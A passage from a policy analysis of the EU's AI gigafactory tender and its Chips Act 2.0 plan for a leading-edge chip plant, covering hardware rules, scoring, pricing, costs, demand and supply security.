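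- Telefónica has prepared a bid in Spain, and Deutsche Telekom and the French group Iliad have also announced plans.

The ÆTHER consortium appears to be the only known bidder to have named European AI hardware. EuroHPC had apparently not published the number of bids or the bidders' names by 5 December, two days after the deadline for large gigafactories.

### Rules on hardware

Consortia may buy chips from Europe or "likeminded countries". According to the launch announcement, *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, they may set aside part of their orders for European start-ups but are not required to. The Commission signed its letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to follow up on the EU's trade deal with the United States. No comparable letters with European chip designers accompany the tender.

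EuroHPC's specifications do not require a later move to European processors either. EuroHPC encourages bidders to consider them by phase 2, but lets each consortium decide whether the chips are mature and competitive enough. It is more demanding about software, expecting consortia to run a European-controlled set of cloud and AI software within four years of opening, with open-source components as far as possible. A site could meet that expectation with only Nvidia GPUs.

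The scoring gives bids with European chips a limited advantage. Evaluators first mark each bid out of 100 for quality, including 12 points for "EU added value", which covers strategic autonomy. Consortia can earn these 12 points by buying European hardware, but also in other ways, such as using European software, protecting data from foreign access or keeping operations under European control. The final score combines the quality mark with marks for scale and service, and for price.

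Bids' scores for scale and price both depend on chip performance. EuroHPC's list of performance scores includes chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google but no European chips, and none from Qualcomm despite the letter of intent. A bidder can propose an unlisted chip by calculating its score from the manufacturer's data. If the chip is half as fast as a rival, the bidder must install twice as many to earn the same points for scale and charge half as much per chip-hour to match the rival on price.

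Bidders must also supply results for both training and inference. Axelera's Europa and VSORA's Jotunn8 only do inference, so a gigafactory would need other accelerators alongside them. The requirement is reasonable for a site that must do both, but it limits today's European chips to supplementing other hardware.

EuroHPC wants the sites to be "immune from extraterritorial interferences". The company that coordinates each consortium must be under European control, and qualified staff must carry out critical operations within the EU. These rules should make it harder for a foreign government to obtain data or shut down a site through its operator.

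They do not protect the supply of chips. In its June presentation, EuroHPC planned to require operators that buy American processors to comply with any US restrictions on their use and to get EuroHPC's approval before moving them elsewhere. The presentation was not legally binding, but the conditions follow from the security commitments in the trade deal. A gigafactory could therefore handle data independently of American law but still be required by its contract to follow American rules on hardware.

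### Size and timing compared with the Chips JU competition

The whole Chips JU competition has about €140 million in EU funding, roughly 3% of the estimated cost of one gigafactory. EuroHPC has secured €1 billion for phase 1 alone, about seven times the Chips JU amount.

EuroHPC expects to select the winning consortia in early 2027, and they must open their gigafactories within 18 months of signing their contracts. If they sign by the middle of 2027, the first sites should be running by the end of 2028. The consortia will need to order their first chips well before the Chips JU's buyers begin purchasing European pods, which will not happen until around spring 2029.

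Phase 2 fits the Chips JU's schedule better. New EU money could become available from 2028, and a consortium would then have up to 12 months to expand its site. If EuroHPC signed the expansion contracts in 2029, the operators could see the Chips JU's test results for European racks before choosing their hardware.

Even a small share of these purchases would matter to European chip designers. Under the 17% cap, the EU's €4 billion for phase 2 implies at least €23.5 billion of spending on computing infrastructure. One per cent of that would be €235 million, nearly twice the roughly €130 million that the Chips JU's buyers might have for hardware.

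But the phase 2 pricing rules may put European designers at a disadvantage. EuroHPC will take each consortium's phase 1 price per unit of performance and adjust it for inflation and the market price of AI computing:

*new price = old price × (0.2 + 0.8 × inflation ratio × computing price ratio)*

The computing price ratio tracks rental rates for one chip each from Nvidia, AMD and Google. If inflation is 5% and rental rates fall by 40%, the new price is 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.05 × 0.6, or about 70% of the old one. An operator that installed European chips would have to offer computing time at this price too, even if the chips cost more for the same performance. Without a separate subsidy, the operator would bear the extra cost.

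EuroHPC could try to negotiate a larger European share when it signs the phase 2 contracts. However, it is asking for plans for both phases now, and winners must expand in line with their proposals. EuroHPC accepts that details will change as technology develops, so a consortium could add European chips voluntarily. Requiring them would be much harder after the award, and bidding for large gigafactories has already closed without such a requirement.

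### The critics and the Commission's answer

CEPS, which warned of an "Nvidia dependency trap", also objects that the EU is copying the American approach of building very large computing sites. The seven gigafactories together must have at least 930 megawatts of power for computing, while OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, alone was planned for about 1,200 megawatts. Europe would adopt an expensive strategy without the spending that makes it work for American companies.

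The Commission is trying to reduce dependence on one supplier by keeping the tender open to all chip designs and lining up three American companies. Like EuroHPC's earlier purchases from AMD, this could help with prices and shortages but not with US export controls.

Open Future is more concerned about the customers. EuroHPC allows hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) to reserve large amounts of capacity in advance as anchor customers. They can run their part of the site independently, and the services they sell from it need not meet the gigafactory's sovereignty conditions. Open Future points out that the companies best able to make such a site profitable may be the ones whose dominance the EU wants to reduce.

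EuroHPC has anticipated part of this criticism. It sees large international customers as a way to get the sites running and covering their costs, particularly in phase 1. Bidders must have a plan and timetable for bringing in more European users, and end-user screening also covers the hyperscalers' capacity. But the specifications do not appear to cap the hyperscalers' share. If European demand grows slowly, an operator with loans to repay will have a strong incentive to keep renting to them.

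The Berlin think tank interface has questioned whether there is demand for the gigafactories and what they are for. It argues that planners should start with the intended users and choose the type and size of site accordingly. Open Future argues that by building very large sites before demand exists, the EU is steering European AI towards methods that need them.

EuroHPC says that at medium sites, half of public buyers' initial computing time will come with tools for developing models, and the other half will be ready-to-use AI services, chiefly for public administrations and small companies. At large sites, 60% will come with development tools and 40% will be ready-to-use services. Ready-to-use services mostly involve inference, which operators can spread across several smaller data centres, so these services are a weak argument for building gigafactories.

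Training a very large model is a better one, because it needs thousands of closely connected chips at once. The public share estimated above would equal the use of a whole medium site, at its phase 1 minimum, for about six weeks a year. Public buyers could train a substantial model in that time if the operator cleared the site for them. EuroHPC asks operators to do this only "on a best-efforts basis", so a European laboratory could have to compete for space with an American cloud company's customers during a training run.

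## The plan for a leading-edge chip plant in the EU

Both the Chips JU's competition and the gigafactory tender leave AI chip manufacturing in Asia. In Chips Act 2.0, the Commission proposes to change this with a plant in the EU that would make and package leading-edge chips on the same site. The project has no budget yet, and analysts disagree about whether Europe should build it.

### What plants in the EU can make today

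The American company Intel makes chips below 10 nanometres at Leixlip, near Dublin. The European Parliamentary Research Service was therefore geographically wrong when it wrote in a May 2026 briefing that the EU lacked the capacity to make such chips and relied entirely on other countries.

| Site | Owner | Most advanced process | Main products | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden, Germany | GlobalFoundries | 22 nm | Low-power chips for cars, phones and industry | In production |
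| Dresden, Germany | ESMC, 70% TSMC | 12 nm | Chips for cars and industry | Production planned for late 2027 |
| Leixlip, Ireland | Intel | Intel 3 | Xeon server processors | In production, expanding |
| Magdeburg, Germany | Intel | Newer than Intel 3 | None | Cancelled in 2025 |

ESMC is a joint venture between TSMC and three European chipmakers, Bosch, Infineon and NXP, which hold 10% each. The plant is costing more than €10 billion, including €5 billion from the German government, and should eventually process 40,000 wafers a month. TSMC used a 12-nanometre process for Nvidia's top data-centre GPU in 2017, so the plant will be about a decade behind in AI chips when it opens.

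Leixlip is much closer to the leading edge. Intel named the plant's Intel 3 process to line up with its competitors' labels, and it falls roughly between TSMC's 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre generations. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) defines an advanced node as 7 nanometres or below, which Intel 3 comfortably meets. TSMC has since moved to 2 nanometres.

The EU therefore has a leading-edge plant, but no European company controls it. The US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025. European chip designers can't count on using the plant either. In the Industry Advisory Group's *European Chips Act 2.0* (2026), 16 semiconductor and technology companies list lack of access to a European plant at 10 nanometres or below among the main obstacles for growing start-ups.

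Intel is spending another €5 billion at Leixlip to make its own products. The money is for new equipment in existing cleanrooms to produce the Xeon 6 and its successor, according to Evertiq's *Intel invests €5 billion to expand manufacturing in Europe* (2026). These are general-purpose processors rather than AI accelerators, though Nvidia uses a Xeon 6 in one of its eight-GPU systems.

Nvidia designs its GPUs for TSMC's processes. To have them made in Leixlip, it would have to redo the physical layout and test the chip again, which would probably take more than a year. The GPUs would also need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and Intel packages its chips outside the EU. Intel had planned a €4.6 billion assembly and test plant in Poland but cancelled it along with the €30 billion Magdeburg project.

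Intel dropped its planned Magdeburg plant even though Germany had promised nearly €10 billion. The company had lost almost $19 billion in 2024, and its new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, stopped building plants ahead of orders. A year later, *Intel's big $5 billion bet on Ireland aims to right the wrongs* (James, 2026) reports, Intel was funding the Leixlip expansion itself because it could not meet demand. In *Intel commits $5.7bn to Xeon production in Ireland*, Dina (2026) expects Intel to spend most of the money by 2027. Upgrading a working site is far quicker than building a new one, and less exposed to market changes during construction.

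### What the 2023 Chips Act achieved

With the 2023 Chips Act, the EU aimed to double its share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors judged this unlikely, citing the Commission's forecast of 11.7%. The share was 9.8% in 2022 and is still below 10% on the Commission's revenue-based measure. All 27 member states have since called the target unrealistic.

Rapid growth in world chip sales has made the target even harder to reach. European Parliament Research gives forecasts of $1.51 trillion for 2026, up 90% from $796 billion in 2025. Much of that growth comes from AI processors and memory, which European companies hardly make.

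The Act did attract investment. In its proposal for the new law, the European Commission counts over €52 billion in public and private commitments to production facilities. Chastanet, an official quoted by Science|Business, credits the Act with reversing "two decades of declining trend" in semiconductors. But the plants that went ahead, such as ESMC, mostly make chips for cars, industry and power equipment. The Commission concedes in its evaluation that "sovereignty has not yet materially improved".

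### The pilot lines

The Chips JU's five pilot lines have a total of €3.7 billion in EU and national funding. Two are directly relevant to AI computing: NanoIC, for processes beyond 2 nanometres, and APECS, for advanced packaging.

Imec runs the NanoIC pilot line at its site in Leuven. The line costs about €2.5 billion. The EU provides €700 million, national and regional governments provide a similar amount, and companies including ASML provide the rest. Researchers there work on transistors in which the gate, the part that switches the current, wraps around a stack of very thin silicon sheets. This reduces the current that leaks through when the transistor is off.

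Imec turns the results into process design kits, which contain the layout rules and transistor models that a designer's software needs. A European company can use a kit to start designing chips for a future process before any factory offers it. The Commission plans to make the kits available through the Chips JU's design platform.

APECS, led by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, has about €730 million in public funding. It develops ways to combine chiplets from different manufacturers and processes. The chiplets can sit side by side, as in today's accelerators, or be stacked, which shortens the connections between them. A designer could, for example, buy the main computing chiplet from TSMC and have a plant in Dresden make a simpler one for input and output.

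Neither line can supply a data centre. A pilot line has only a few machines of each type, and its engineers keep changing the process to try out new ideas. A factory has to repeat the same steps on thousands of wafers with very few defects. A simple model shows why this matters so much for AI chips:

*share of working chips = e^(−defects per cm² × chip area in cm²)*

A large AI processor has an area of about 8 cm². Only about 2% of chips that size work when there are 0.5 defects per cm², compared with about 45% when there are 0.1. Designers can make some of the faulty chips usable by switching off the defective parts, but manufacturers still need a low defect rate to make a profit. They lower the rate by processing large numbers of wafers, tracing the defects and correcting the process, and they need paying customers during this work.

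The Commission draws a similar lesson from the 2023 Act, writing that "market-scale production does not emerge automatically from technological capability alone". The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2026) describe "Lab to Fab Accelerators" to help companies adopt the pilot lines' technologies, particularly in packaging. The Commission proposes the new plant to address the same problem for leading-edge chips.

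### The proposed plant

The plant would be a "strategic project", a new category in Chips Act 2.0 for investments that may receive EU money and whose permits must be fast-tracked. The Commission says it will treat the plant "with the highest priority". Unlike Leixlip, the plant would combine leading-edge manufacture with chiplet integration and 3D packaging, the first site in the EU to do so.

van Gerven (2026), in *EU doesn’t give up on leading-edge manufacturing ambitions*, describes it as a sub-2-nanometre plant and notes that the Commission also envisages a memory plant. An AI accelerator needs both, so without European high-bandwidth memory the new plant would still rely on imports.

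Pilot production could start between 2030 and 2033. Volume production would probably follow a year or two later, so the plant is unlikely to supply many chips before the mid-2030s. TSMC plans to begin producing its 1.4-nanometre generation in 2028. A European plant that opened with a comparable process would be several years behind, but it would still be useful if its chips were reliable and available.

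Press reports have put the plant's cost at up to €50 billion. The Commission gives around €20 billion as an example cost for an advanced plant, but that excludes developing a new manufacturing process. The closest comparison is Rapidus, a company founded in Japan in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips with technology from IBM and help from imec. By late 2025, its plans required more than ¥7 trillion (about €40 billion) by the early 2030s. The €50 billion figure is therefore high but believable.

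According to Feedbagel's *European Commission explores new semiconductor factory as part of Chips Act 2.0*, the Commission and two research hubs are considering the factory. Research institutes can supply the manufacturing process but have never run a large commercial plant, and no European chipmaker has manufactured anything close to 2 nanometres. The Commission considered relying on foreign companies such as TSMC to build plants in Europe, but preferred to turn the pilot lines' results into "made in Europe" technology. The plant may still need a foreign partner.

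The Commission wants to fund the plant with public and private money, including EU support from the proposed European Competitiveness Fund. Germany offered about a third of the cost of Intel's planned plant in Magdeburg and is paying up to half the cost of ESMC's in Dresden. At those rates, taxpayers would contribute roughly €17–25 billion to a €50 billion plant. The Commission has proposed a little over €50 billion for all digital technologies in the fund from 2028 to 2034, so the plant would take a large share unless member states paid most of the subsidy.

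Chipmakers worry about the rest of the budget. ESIA, the European chip industry's association, asks for ring-fenced funding for semiconductors, from joint research to industrial deployment, in its *Multiannual Financial Framework 2028-2034* (2026). The Industry Advisory Group has asked for €30–60 billion in EU funding for the whole sector over seven years.

The proposed law has gone to the European Parliament's industry committee, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026), updated on 20 November. Neither Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, appears to have adopted a position yet. The institutions aim to adopt the law by mid-2027. Even then, the plant would need a separate funding decision and probably a company willing to invest.

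### Would a plant make Europe's supply secure?

The Commission argues that Europe needs to make its own advanced chips for AI, defence and other critical uses. If a war or blockade cut off chip supplies from Taiwan, European companies with designs ready for the plant could keep getting chips. In a shortage, the Commission could also require a plant that had received public support to put critical European orders first.

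This protection would be limited, because Nvidia and AMD could not quickly move their GPUs to the European process, for the same reasons they could not move them to Leixlip. The plant would mainly protect customers who had chosen it in advance, so the shortage of European AI chip designers is also a problem for security of supply.

The plant would also depend on American equipment and design software. US export rules can cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, as European companies have already found when selling to China. A European plant would reduce the risk from a crisis in Taiwan much more than the risk of pressure from Washington.

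### Would it have enough customers?

The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Chips Act 2.0 Finally Match Resources to Rhetoric?* argues that Europe has little demand for leading-edge chips, since its carmakers and other industrial companies mostly use older types. The think tank would rather see the money go to equipment, research and other areas where Europe is already strong. As a warning, it cites Magdeburg, where Intel reportedly cancelled a plant because of weak demand.

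The planned gigafactories would need too few chips to keep such a plant busy. Their phase 2 minimums total 600,000 H100-equivalents, or about 83,000 Rubin GPUs. If each GPU needed four large dies and each wafer yielded 60, a plant the size of ESMC could make them all in about four days. Replacing the chips every few years would add only a few days of production each time.

A plant this expensive has to run nearly full. For example, a €50 billion plant that could process 40,000 wafers a month and charged €25,000 per wafer would bring in at most €12 billion a year. If the owner spread the investment over five years, as chipmakers often do with equipment, it would cost €10 billion a year before staff, energy and materials. At 70% of capacity, revenue would fall to €8.4 billion. Subsidies covering half the investment would make the project much easier to finance, but the plant would still need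 large, regular orders.

The plant's customers don't have to be European. TSMC built its business in Taiwan largely on orders from American companies. AI companies are short of chips now and might welcome another supplier, especially one outside Taiwan. They would still expect competitive prices and a low defect rate, and a new manufacturer would struggle to offer either at first. Today's shortage also doesn't guarantee orders in the mid-2030s. Within a year, Intel went from cancelling plants to being unable to meet demand, and demand could fall just as quickly.

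The Commission accepts that demand is a weakness, and warns in its evaluation of the 2023 Act that new capacity could go partly unused unless buyers coordinate their orders. In its final opinion on the new proposal, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board still found the analysis of the risk of wasting money "not sufficiently developed".

Chip design and packaging would cost much less than the plant. A tenth of the plant's reported cost, €5 billion, would pay for about 80 grants the size of Axelera's for Titania, or for a large packaging plant like the one the Singaporean company Silicon Box has planned in Novara, Italy, for €3.2 billion. Such investments could produce results before 2030 and create customers for a later chip plant. They are a better first step than a leading-edge plant but not a full substitute, because Europe would still depend on TSMC in the meantime.

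### Equipment as bargaining power

The German Marshall Fund and the trade association DigitalEurope want the EU to strengthen its position in technologies that other countries need from it. The member states call this "indispensability". The idea is that the US or China will hesitate to cut Europe off if Europe can retaliate, above all with ASML's lithography machines.

This costs far less than a plant, and Europe already has the machines. But the threat is hard to use because ASML relies on American technology and Europe needs TSMC's chips. National governments also control most export licences, so the EU could not restrict ASML's sales without the Netherlands' agreement.

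The United States set ceilings for 17 EU states in its AI diffusion rule despite ASML's monopoly. The Netherlands and Germany, which make the machines and their key parts, were exempt, but so were several EU countries with no comparable role. There is also no clear evidence that the United States withdrew the rule because of ASML.

ASML's monopoly may not last. Feedbagel links to a report that Chinese scientists in Shenzhen have built a prototype machine for making advanced chips. A prototype is far from a reliable product, and ASML is still improving its own machines, so Europe's advantage should last for some years. That advantage could help the EU negotiate better access to foreign chips, but it would not replace them if the supply stopped.
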